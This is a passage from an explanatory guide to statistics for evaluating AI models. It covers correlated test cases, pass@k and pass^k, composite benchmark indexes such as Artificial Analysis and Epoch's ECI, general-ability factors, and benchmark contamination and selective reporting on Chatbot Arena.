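A simpler formula helps with planning. If each group has m cases and results within a group have correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tried this on GSM-Symbolic, which makes many variants of each maths problem by changing details in a template. For the small maths model in the experiment, ρ was about 0.74. With ten variants from each of ten templates, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.74, or 7.7, so 100 problems carry about as much information as 13 unrelated ones. Scores on such sets had a standard deviation of 9.2 points, compared with 2.7 for sets that used 100 different templates. Ordinary 95% intervals for the ten-template sets contained the right score only 51%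 of the time.

The effect is much smaller when the problems in a group are less closely related. For problems from the same software project in SWE-bench Verified, ρ was only about 0.04 for a typical agent. Forty problems from two projects still gave only about as much information as 26 drawn at random from the whole benchmark.

Clustered standard errors also fail when there are very few groups. If all 40 problems come from one project, the results contain no information about how much projects differ. Qiu suggests estimating ρ from earlier agents' results on the same benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, using three earlier agents worked nearly as well as using ten.

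The shop could make this mistake by asking a language model to turn five complaints into 50. If ρ were 0.5, those 50 cases would give about as much information as nine independent ones. Collecting 50 different complaints would be better, even if some are dull. The matched pairs from the refund example are less of a problem. An agent that refunds everybody passes one case in each pair and fails the other, so results within a pair may be negatively correlated, which would make the average more precise.

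### Once in k trials, or every time

Repeated trials can also show how consistent an agent is. Two common measures are pass@k, the chance that at least one of k trials on a case succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k succeed. Both are averaged across cases. pass@k suits jobs in which something can pick out the good attempt, such as code with reliable tests. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k for customer service and similar work, where consistency matters because, for example, a customer requesting a refund gets only one decision.

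An average score doesn't determine either measure. All three agents below pass 75% of their trials.

| How the agent reaches 75% | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|
| Passes every case 75% of the time | 98% | 42% |
| Always passes half the cases, and passes the others half the time | 94% | 56% |
| Always passes three-quarters of the cases, and never passes the rest | 75% | 75% |

The values in the first row are 1 − 0.25³ and 0.75³ = 42%. In the second row, pass^3 is the average of 100% for the easy half and 0.5³ = 12.5% for the other half. Anthropic uses the 42% to illustrate pass^k, but an agent that averages 75% has a pass^3 of 42% only if it is equally reliable on every case. If its reliability varies between cases, its pass^3 is higher.

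Real agents tend to fall between these extremes. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites the original τ-bench results from 2024, in which GPT-4o passed 61% of trials in the online shop and had a pass^8 of 25%. If GPT-4o had had a 61% chance of passing every case, its pass^8 would have been only 2%, so it must have been very reliable on some cases and much worse on others.

To estimate pass^k and pass@k, a team runs each case T times, with T at least as large as k, and counts the successes, c. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, then the estimate for each case is C(c, k)/C(T, k) for pass^k and 1 − C(T − c, k)/C(T, k) for pass@k. The team then averages each measure over the cases. If an agent passes a case in six of eight trials, its estimated pass^3 is 20/56, or 36%, and its estimated pass@3 is 100%, because any three of the eight trials include at least one success. Cubing the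 observed 75% pass rate would give 42% for pass^3 instead. On average, that shortcut makes pass^k too high, and the corresponding one makes pass@k too low, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) points out for pass@k.

Official guidance increasingly calls for repeated trials. NIST introduced a draft guide in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft identifies the same two sources of variation as Miller but treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers, who run each task five times, want repeated trials to be a basic requirement. They argue that an agent that always fails on the same cases is easier to manage than one that fails unpredictably, because its developers know what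 to fix. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose guide builds on NIST's draft, advises evaluators to run several trials per item, choose the number of items with a power analysis where possible, and report uncertainty. It also warns that the choice between pass@k, a majority vote and a plain average changes what the test measures.

Most of the shop's customers ask only once, so the plain average is the best estimate of how many get the right result. pass^k is more useful for deciding which kinds of request the agent can handle without supervision. The shop can also use a paired test to compare the consistency of two agents, A and B. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) does this by recording whether each task succeeded in every run. The shop would do the same, then count the cases that only A passed every time and the cases that only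 B did.

### When 20 to 50 cases are enough

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple cases drawn from real failures. This is far fewer than the 1,000 cases recommended elsewhere, but it can be enough early in development, when a single change often has a large effect. Suppose a new prompt raises an agent's score from 8 to 16 out of 20, with nine cases newly passing and one newly failing. The exact test gives p = 0.02, so 20 cases are enough to show that the prompt helped.

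Small sets are also good for finding faults. If a fault affects one request in ten, 20 randomly chosen requests have an 88% chance of including at least one that triggers it, and 50 have a 99% chance. One failure is enough to start looking for the cause, without estimating a failure rate. A rarer fault, affecting 1% of requests, has only about a 40% chance of turning up among 50, so a shop worried about refunds to strangers should write cases that target them.

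Fifty cases are too few to rank agents whose scores are close, or to confirm that a mature agent has improved by 2 or 3 points. Agent benchmarks are often small because each case is expensive. When models solve some of the cases and fail others, the difference between two scores is as noisy as on any other test of that size. This is true even if nobody could solve the problems by guessing, which people sometimes give as a defense of small benchmarks. Wang accepts that one success can be enough if the problem is, for example, an important open question in mathematics. Wang also thinks that smaller and harder evals will need to extract more information from each case than a pass or a fail. In a job interview, for example, a few hard questions can reveal a lot because the interviewer also sees how the candidate reached the answer.

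## Combining several benchmarks into one number

Google released its model Gemini 3 with a table of results on nineteen benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. Nineteen comparisons are hard to keep in mind, so companies and research groups publish indexes that reduce such a table to one number. The makers of an index have to choose the benchmarks, put the scores on a common scale, weight them, and decide how to handle models with missing scores. Reasonable people can make these choices differently and rank the same models in a different order, even when every score is valid and precise.

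### Three ways to average

Suppose two models, A and B, have taken three evals.

| | Eval 1 | Eval 2 | Eval 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| B | 60 | 45 | 55 | 53.3 |

A leads on the plain average because its 30-point advantage on eval 1 outweighs B's five-point advantage on each of the others. But a point may represent a bigger difference on some evals than on others. Suppose models in current use score from 0 to 100 on eval 1, but only from 35 to 60 on evals 2 and 3. Five points is then a fifth of the range on those two. To adjust for this, an index can rescale each score to (score − low) / (high − low).

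| | Eval 1 | Eval 2 | Eval 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Now B leads. Rescaling the scores in effect reweights them. Equal weights on the rescaled scores rank the models the same way as weights of 1/9, 4/9 and 4/9 on the raw scores. A leads only if eval 1 has more than a seventh of the raw weight. The right weights depend on what the reader wants a model for, so they can't be calculated from the scores.

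The usual method is to average the raw scores. In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) argued that these averages may have created an "illusion of progress" and proposed borrowing voting rules from social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions. HELM, a large suite from Stanford University, ranks models by one such rule, the mean win rate. This is the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins, averaged over its opponents and the evals. With only two models, if B beats A on two evals and loses on the third, B's mean win rate is 2/3 and A's is 1/3.

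Then two more models join.

| | Scores | Wins on each eval | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90, 40, 50 | 3, 2, 2 | 7/9 = 0.78 |
| B | 60, 45, 55 | 0, 3, 3 | 6/9 = 0.67 |
| C | 70, 30, 30 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/9 = 0.11 |
| D | 80, 30, 30 | 2, 0, 0 | 2/9 = 0.22 |

A is now ahead of B because C and D both beat B on eval 1 but are worse than A on every eval. Neither A's nor B's scores have changed. Rescaling has the same weakness if the makers take each range from the lowest and highest scores on the list. With only A and B, B is ahead by 0.67 to 0.33, and with all four models, A is ahead by 0.82 to 0.67. Ranges fixed in advance avoid the problem.

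Adding a weak model can change the order of real models too. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) used HELM's results on MMLU to rank 15 models on questions about world history. They averaged each model's ranks for accuracy, speed and brevity, which produces the same order as mean win rate. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. They then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude 3 Opus. Claude 3 Opus therefore fell one place on speed and dropped to fifth overall, behind GPT-3.5. Adding one weak model changed the order near the top in 44 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

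### When a score is missing

Models' averages are comparable only if every model has a score on every eval. If A's developer never published the 40 on eval 2, A's average would rise from 60 to 70. Counting a missing score as zero would instead lower the average of a model that nobody tested on that eval. A zero makes sense only when the missing result is itself a failure, such as when the model cannot read the images in a test.

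Another option is to estimate the missing score from those of similar models. Epoch AI did this in its analysis of benchmark scores, filling each gap using the five most similar models. These estimates can make models look more alike than they are, which makes unusual strengths harder to find. The safest solution is to test every model on every benchmark. Artificial Analysis does this for its index, running all the evals itself with the same prompts and rules for every model.

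### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from November 2026, is a weighted average of nine evals in four categories. Each category counts for 25%.

| Category | Eval | Test cases | Weight | Index points per test case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 91 | 15% | Elo rating |
| | AutomationBench-AA | 657 | 5% | 0.008 |
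| | GDP.pdf | 100 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 15% | 0.11 |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 10% | 0.15 |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 70 | 15% | 0.21 |
| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 40 | 10% | 0.25 |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1, accuracy | 3,000 | 10% | 0.003 |
| | AA-Omniscience v1.1, avoiding hallucination | 3,000 | 5% | Varies |
| | HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 10% | 0.01 |

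AA-Briefcase tests models on multi-week office projects with thousands of files. AutomationBench-AA tests them on workflows across simulated business apps, and GDP.pdf tests them on questions about long professional documents. Terminal-Bench-Science covers research work in several sciences, and AA-Omniscience consists of factual questions that a model may decline to answer.

The last column is each benchmark's weight divided by its number of test cases. One physics problem in CritPt counts as much as 25 questions in HLE-Diamond, so chance results on a few dozen cases can move the index noticeably. The benchmarks also use different grading rules, but the index adds up their percentages as if 40% on one were equivalent to 40% on another. A GDP.pdf answer earns nothing unless it meets every criterion, while AutomationBench-AA gives partial credit for each completed objective, but nothing if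 the model breaks a rule along the way.

AA-Briefcase doesn't produce a percentage at all. It produces an Elo rating, a scale from chess that describes how often a model beats its opponents and has no natural zero or maximum. Artificial Analysis sets GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort to 1000 and converts every rating with the formula

clamp((Elo − 500) / 2000)

where "clamp" means that results below 0 become 0 and results above 1 become 1. GPT-5.5 therefore gets (1000 − 500) / 2000 = 0.25, which is worth 3.75 index points at a weight of 15%. Each further 100 Elo points are worth 0.75. If the divisor were 1000, they would be worth 1.5, so the choice of range affects the index as much as the stated weight does. Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating when it adds the model, which keeps later arrivals from changing old scores, and it may update the range as models improve.

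Even a component with a small weight can affect the index noticeably. Artificial Analysis subtracts the hallucination rate from 1 and gives the result a weight of 5%. A model that cut its rate from 59% to 4% would gain (0.59 − 0.04) × 5 = 2.75 index points. To gain as much from accuracy on the same questions, it would have to answer 825 more of the 3,000 correctly. To gain as much from Terminal-Bench 4.0, it would have to solve about 18 more of the 66 test cases.

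That would have been a large gain in January 2026, when GPT-5.2 led version 4.0 with 51 points, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 49 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview with 48. These scores come from *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, whose founder Andrew Ng has invested in Artificial Analysis. The article defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all answers, but it reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which is impossible under that definition. Both figures are possible if the rate is wrong answers divided by all questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined to answer.

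On that reading, a model that declined all 3,000 questions would have a hallucination rate of zero and get the full five points, much like the do-nothing agent that passes a badly designed test. No developer would ship such a model, and it would get none of the ten points for accuracy, which limits how much declining could help its overall score.

Artificial Analysis also publishes indexes for particular professions, which use many of the same evals with different weights. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* bases the weights on how often each capability comes up in a field's work. AutomationBench-AA counts for 5% of the Legal Index and 35% of the Strategy & Ops Index. Avoiding hallucination counts for 15% of the Legal Index, presumably because an invented court case can do a lawyer serious harm. At that weight, the same cut from 59% to 4% would add 8.25 points to the index.

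### Ten constituents, ten months later

Artificial Analysis revises its index often. Between January and November 2026, it removed, replaced or revised all ten of the evals in version 4.0.

| Eval in version 4.0 | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | Revised in 4.1 and 4.3.2, removed in 5.0 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | Replaced by τ³-Banking in 4.1, then by AutomationBench-AA in 4.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | Replaced by Terminal-Bench 2.1 in 4.1, then by Terminal-Bench 4.0 in 4.3 |
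| SciCode | Regraded in 4.2, removed in 5.0 |
| AA-LCR | Revised in 4.2, removed in 5.0 |
| AA-Omniscience | Revised in 5.0, with half as many questions |
| IFBench | Removed in 4.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Removed in 5.0, which added HLE-Diamond |
| GPQA Diamond | Removed in 4.2 |
| CritPt | Replaced in 5.0 by the hard subset of CritPt v2 |

Revising an index is reasonable because it needs evals on which the leading models still differ, and some of the revisions corrected faulty questions or answer keys. But scores of 51 in January and 51 in November are results on different tests. If a chart joins them with a line, a flat stretch could mean that models stopped improving or that the tests became harder.

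The weights also changed. Evals of agents made up 25% of the index in January and 34% in June. In October, after Artificial Analysis had renamed the category and moved GDP.pdf into it, the figure was 25% again. A model that scored 60 on those evals and 40 on everything else would have had 45 points with January's weights and 46.8 with June's. The way an eval is scored can also change while its name and questions stay the same. In version 4.1.1, Artificial Analysis switched to a new LLM judge for three evals, and in September it updated the panels of judges that compare models' work.

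A reader can compare two models fairly if both scores come from the same version of the index. To show a trend over time, somebody has to run the old models on the new tests, or link the old and new scales using models that were run on both sets of tests.

### Diversity against stability

The choice of weights can change the ranking. In some suites it makes little difference, but mainly because their tasks measure much the same thing. Zhang and Hardt (2024) studied this in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates.

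Zhang and Hardt measured diversity by how much the model rankings differ between tasks in a suite, from 0 for complete agreement to 1 for unrelated rankings. To measure stability in suites that average scores, they replaced some of the correct answers in each task with random ones. Replacing half of a task's correct answers halves every gap between models on that task. The models stay in the same order, but the task has less influence on the average, exactly as if its weight were halved. Zhang and Hardt then searched for the share of answers to replace in each task that would change the overall ranking most.

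| Suite | Disagreement between tasks | Pairs of models that changed order |
|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% |
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.82 | 54% |

The Open LLM Leaderboard, run by the company Hugging Face, ranked open-weight models on six tasks, from common sense to mathematics. Of the three suites, its tasks differed most in how they ranked the models, and its overall ranking was the easiest to overturn. Across the suites, the correlation between the diversity of the tasks' rankings and the instability of the overall ranking was 0.96.

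Part of this result is arithmetic, since no choice of weights can change the order if the models rank the same on every task. The 54% is also a worst case, because the search could reduce a task's influence to almost nothing. When Zhang and Hardt required each task to keep at least half its correct answers, 13% of the pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard still changed order, and one of its 100 models moved about 45 places. Many index makers have deliberately changed the weights of tasks by more than that limit allows. Anyone with the scores on each eval can recompute an index with several plausible sets of weights and trust the parts of the ranking that stay the same.

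Zhang and Hardt also tested eleven suites that rank models by win rate. They took the top fifth of the models in each suite and tried to reorder them by adding models from the rest. In more than half of the suites, at least one top model moved half the length of the list or more. The link with diversity was weaker, with a correlation of 0.61, possibly because they had to estimate many missing scores.

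No voting rule removes the problem altogether. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, no method of combining rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. For benchmarks, the method must produce a consistent ranking of models from any combination of task rankings. No single task should always decide the result, a model ahead on every task should finish ahead, and the order of two models should not depend on a third.

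If models are compared two at a time by majority vote across metrics, other models can't affect the result of each comparison, but the results can form a cycle. In HELM's results on formal logic, Gordienko and colleagues found that GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. They searched through combinations of three metrics and found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. An index that contains only accuracy scores would probably have fewer cycles, because accuracy often conflicts with speed.

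Gordienko and colleagues object that Arrow's theorem requires a method to handle every possible combination of rankings, while real metrics don't produce them all. Cycles cannot occur if, for example, the models fit on a single line, perhaps from small to large, and each metric ranks models lower the further they are from its own best point on the line. This held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they examined, or about 41%. The makers of an index can check whether it holds for their own data before choosing a method.

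### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index solves the problem of changing tests in a different way. Instead of averaging scores, it estimates how capable each model is and how difficult each benchmark is, both at once and on the same scale. The method is an adaptation of item response theory, which testing organisations use to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

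expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which is its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which controls how quickly scores rise as models become more capable. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, show the effect of the slope.

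| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models near its own difficulty better, but WeirdML remains informative over a wider range.

Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose every slope is 0.1. Model P scores 50% on an easy benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. Model Q scores 90% on the same benchmark, which puts it 22 points above P. Q also scores 50% on a hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty equals Q's capability. Model R has taken only the hard benchmark and scores 73%, which puts it ten points above Q and therefore 32 points above P.

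Everything in this example depends on Q. If Q had seen some of the easy questions in training and would otherwise have scored 80%, the gap between P and R would be about 24 points instead of 32. The real index has many more links. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, fewer than a fifth of the possible combinations. The index has since grown to 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

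The combined scores are meaningful only relative to each other. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives every other model a 90% interval for its position relative to those two. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because scores near either end give little information about its position. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it. This linearity is more a convention than a discovery about intelligence. It follows from the formula, in which a ten-point gain always multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, about 2.2 for WeirdML and 8.2 for ARC-AGI.

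The method's biggest assumption is that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues say this isn't true and that they assumed it for simplicity. They checked how much it matters by predicting each score from the fitted values. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for 81% of the variation on average. The errors followed a pattern, with Claude models scoring higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench.

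They also compared the index with METR's time horizons, a different measure of what agents can do. Their capability estimates predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit. The median R² for single benchmarks was 0.62. Six benchmarks predicted it better than the combined estimate did, but each had at most 13 models in common with METR's data, and a close fit is easier to get with so few points.

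The choice of benchmarks affects the ECI even though nobody sets its weights by hand. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its influence, even with the same questions and answers. They think their selection leans towards mathematics and reasoning. The index also leaves out benchmarks with Elo ratings because the formula only works with scores between 0 and 1, so it could not include AA-Briefcase in its present form.

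Some of the scores come from developers, who may publish only the flattering ones. Epoch AI reduces this bias by running evals itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards. It also warns that developers can train models to do well on particular benchmarks, and sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the index would make the gap between open and closed models look smaller than it is.

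The index covers periods much longer than the useful life of any one benchmark. Ho and colleagues used theirs to look for a change in the pace of progress, and found that the leading models improved almost twice as fast after about April 2024 as before. The evidence for that date is weak, because the same method detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that didn't contain one.

Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that these keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimate only the models' capabilities. A model with a general ECI of 155 can then have a mathematics ECI of 160, which means it does as well in mathematics as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160.

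### Is there one general ability?

A single number is a better summary if models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others, and they usually do. Epoch AI compared how models ranked on pairs of benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for those in different categories.

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed a similar pattern in people, whose scores on very different mental tests tend to rise together. He called the shared part g, for general intelligence. To measure it, researchers often use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation. This sum, called the first component, typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

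| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Share of the variation in the general factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Created in 2023 or later | About half |
| Ilić and Gignac, as Krakauer reports | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

These figures partly reflect progress over time. A list that runs from 2019 to 2025 includes early models that score badly on everything and late ones that score well on everything, so almost any two benchmarks will rank them similarly. Krakauer's 19 models range from Llama 2 to the first reasoning models. When he separated models by release date, using four of the benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four from September 2024 onwards. He suggests that models have begun to specialise, but four models are too few to show this. With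 so few, the first component would account for at least a third of the variation whatever the scores were.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger analysis, covering answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. It compared several explanations of why the models' answers were correlated. The best explanation combined a general ability with a separate ability for each benchmark. Its average error in predicting answers it had not been fitted to was 0.21, compared with 0.23 for a general ability alone and 0.22 for six unrelated abilities. These differences are small, but the six unrelated abilities also fitted the correlations between questions worst. A more flexible version fitted those correlations best but predicted new answers much worse, with an error of 0.32, a sign that it had partly fitted noise.

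Hardy and colleagues also found that who submitted a model explained about 9% of the variation relevant to rankings, more than the model's architecture did. Many entries on that leaderboard were modified copies of a few base models, so 4,000 entries amount to far fewer independent observations, and the results may not carry over to the leading commercial models.

The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts Ilić's finding of a single factor with the three factors that Burnell and colleagues found: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. It attributes the conflict partly to the choice of tests, because an analysis can only find abilities that its tests cover.

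Epoch AI's analysis also found a second component, though it was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at working as agents but poor at vision and mathematics. The five highest were all Claude models, which is why the analysis has "Claudiness" in its title. Two models with the same general score could differ widely on this second component, and an index that gave more weight to agent tasks would favour the one that scored higher on it.

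When benchmarks share a strong general factor, an index can reliably rank models that differ widely, such as models released two years apart, because nearly any set of weights will put them in the same order. The choice of weights matters more for competing models released in the same month, because their general scores are often close.

The factor doesn't explain why scores rise together, and Epoch AI describes two possibilities. There may be a single underlying ability, so that improving it improves everything. Or there may be many unrelated abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Both would produce similar benchmark scores, but only the first would make a high index score a good reason to expect success on a kind of work that no benchmark covers. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the second, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents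 did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. A better test would be to give models an unusual task absent from their training and see whether the results follow the general factor, but outsiders don't know what the training contained.

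## What happens to a benchmark after publication

Scores on a benchmark usually rise after publication, and better models are only one possible reason. Suppose the shop publishes its refund cases as a benchmark. Last year's best model passed 60% of them, and a new one passes 90%. Four processes could explain the rise.

| Process | What the developer did | Check that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Trained the model on the shop's cases or close copies, perhaps by accident | The score falls on new cases of the same kind |
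| Training towards the format | Trained the model on thousands of other support chats with the same layout | The lead shrinks when the format changes, or when every model gets the same practice |
| Selective reporting | Tested 20 versions and published the best result | The score falls when somebody retests the published version |
| Mastery | Built a model that is better at handling refunds | The score survives all three checks |

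Several of these can happen at once, so a failed check rarely explains the whole rise.

### GSM1k, a fresh copy of an old test

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes a well-known early check for contamination. Researchers at Scale AI commissioned GSM1k, a new set of problems in the style of GSM8K, a grade-school maths set that had been public since 2021. Human writers saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that needed a similar number of steps. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded any on which the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 remained after the checks and a final selection to make the answers similar in size to GSM8K's.

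The team checked whether the copy was harder than the original, since that could also explain lower scores. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. Two old models that could not have trained on GSM8K also scored about the same on both sets.

Newer models' accuracy fell by up to 8% from GSM8K to the new problems in GSM1k, and almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test problems also tended to drop further (a rank correlation of about 0.6), which suggests that some had partly memorised it. But even Phi-2, whose accuracy fell by 6%, solved over half of the new problems, so it could do more than reproduce memorised answers.

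The leading models of the time, including GPT, Gemini and Claude models, showed little or no drop. Their developers may have cleaned the training data more carefully, or the models may have reasoned well enough that seeing the problems beforehand made no difference. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company probably didn't clean the data for that model alone.

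### Copies in other words

Developers often remove training text that shares long runs of words with a benchmark, but this filter misses reworded copies. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions of the questions and synthetic data can remain after the exact copies are removed. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search tool that also matches reworded text, and lists 36 benchmark items that only this kind of search flagged.

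In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all the data from the later stages of training Olmo 3, an open model, for items with the same content as a test question but different wording. They found at least one for 76% of the test problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. This can happen without cheating, because many basic Python exercises resemble each other and a large collection of them will probably include equivalents of the test questions.

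The researchers then trained models on such duplicates. Accuracy rose by up to 22 percentage points in controlled experiments, and by 10 to 11 points when duplicates were about as common as in real training data, though the effect varied between benchmarks. Accuracy also rose on questions from the same benchmark that had no duplicates in the training data, but the gains mostly didn't extend to other benchmarks that test similar abilities.

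GSM1k's problems were written to closely resemble GSM8K's, so a model trained on near-copies of GSM8K could do well on both. The leading models' results are therefore good evidence that they didn't depend on memorised answers, but weaker evidence that their skill extended to other kinds of maths problem. A separate benchmark of the same ability would test that better.

Developers can search their own training data for test material. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test cases from 12 groups of benchmarks, including τ²-bench. The team looked for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meanings. They left out reference answers, so the search could miss training text that contained an answer without the question. Outsiders can rarely search a commercial model's training data, so they have to infer contamination from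 how the model behaves.

### Practising the format

A model can also score higher after training on questions that only resemble those in the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, and don't consider it malpractice. For example, a developer might add question-and-answer data early in training, or choose the mix of training data by its effect on benchmark scores.

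One study compared 56 models from before and after November 2023, when developers were starting to describe training models on questions similar to those in benchmarks. With the same amount of training compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on similar questions. The gap shrank to about half a point on both benchmarks and was no longer statistically significant, mostly because the older models improved far more than the newer ones.

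Researchers tested this explanation on older models only, giving some of them the extra training. This produced gaps of 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, similar to the original ones. When all the models received the same training, the gaps almost disappeared.

Another experiment separated the effect of practice from that of memorised questions. The usual way to score ARC and HellaSwag is to check which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no clear advantage with this method, but they had a large lead on the same questions when the researchers listed the options and asked the models to pick one, as in MMLU. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so the lead more likely came from practice with multiple choice.

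Whether this kind of training makes a score misleading depends on how the reader uses the score. A shop that wants an agent for refund chats benefits if the developer trained the agent on thousands of similar chats, but the agent's score on such chats would mislead someone who took it as evidence of general reasoning ability.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Developers can also get a higher score without changing any model, by testing several and publishing the best result. The best-known dispute over this concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses and, like Elo, accounts for the strength of its opponents.

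*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had tested many unreleased model variants on the site without having to publish every score. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 variants, shortly before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10, by the paper's count. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good, because the highest score tends to be lucky. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069. Four other models were rated between them. The 95% intervals extended about 21 points either side, which implies a standard error of about 11. With errors of that size, the higher of two identical copies' scores would on average be 6 points too high,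 and the highest of 27 about 22 points too high.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test them if there was capacity, and that Cohere itself had tested nine in 2025. It also correctly pointed out that the two copies' intervals overlapped, but Singh and colleagues had described their experiment as a test of what a developer could gain when quality didn't differ.

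The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues reported in one passage of their paper that testing 10 variants added about 100 points in their simulations, and in another that testing 20 variants added about 50. LMArena objected that the result depended on the spread the researchers chose for the simulated scores. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is what a standard error of about 5 points would produce. Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private variants' scores, so nobody outside the companies and LMArena knows how much Meta gained.

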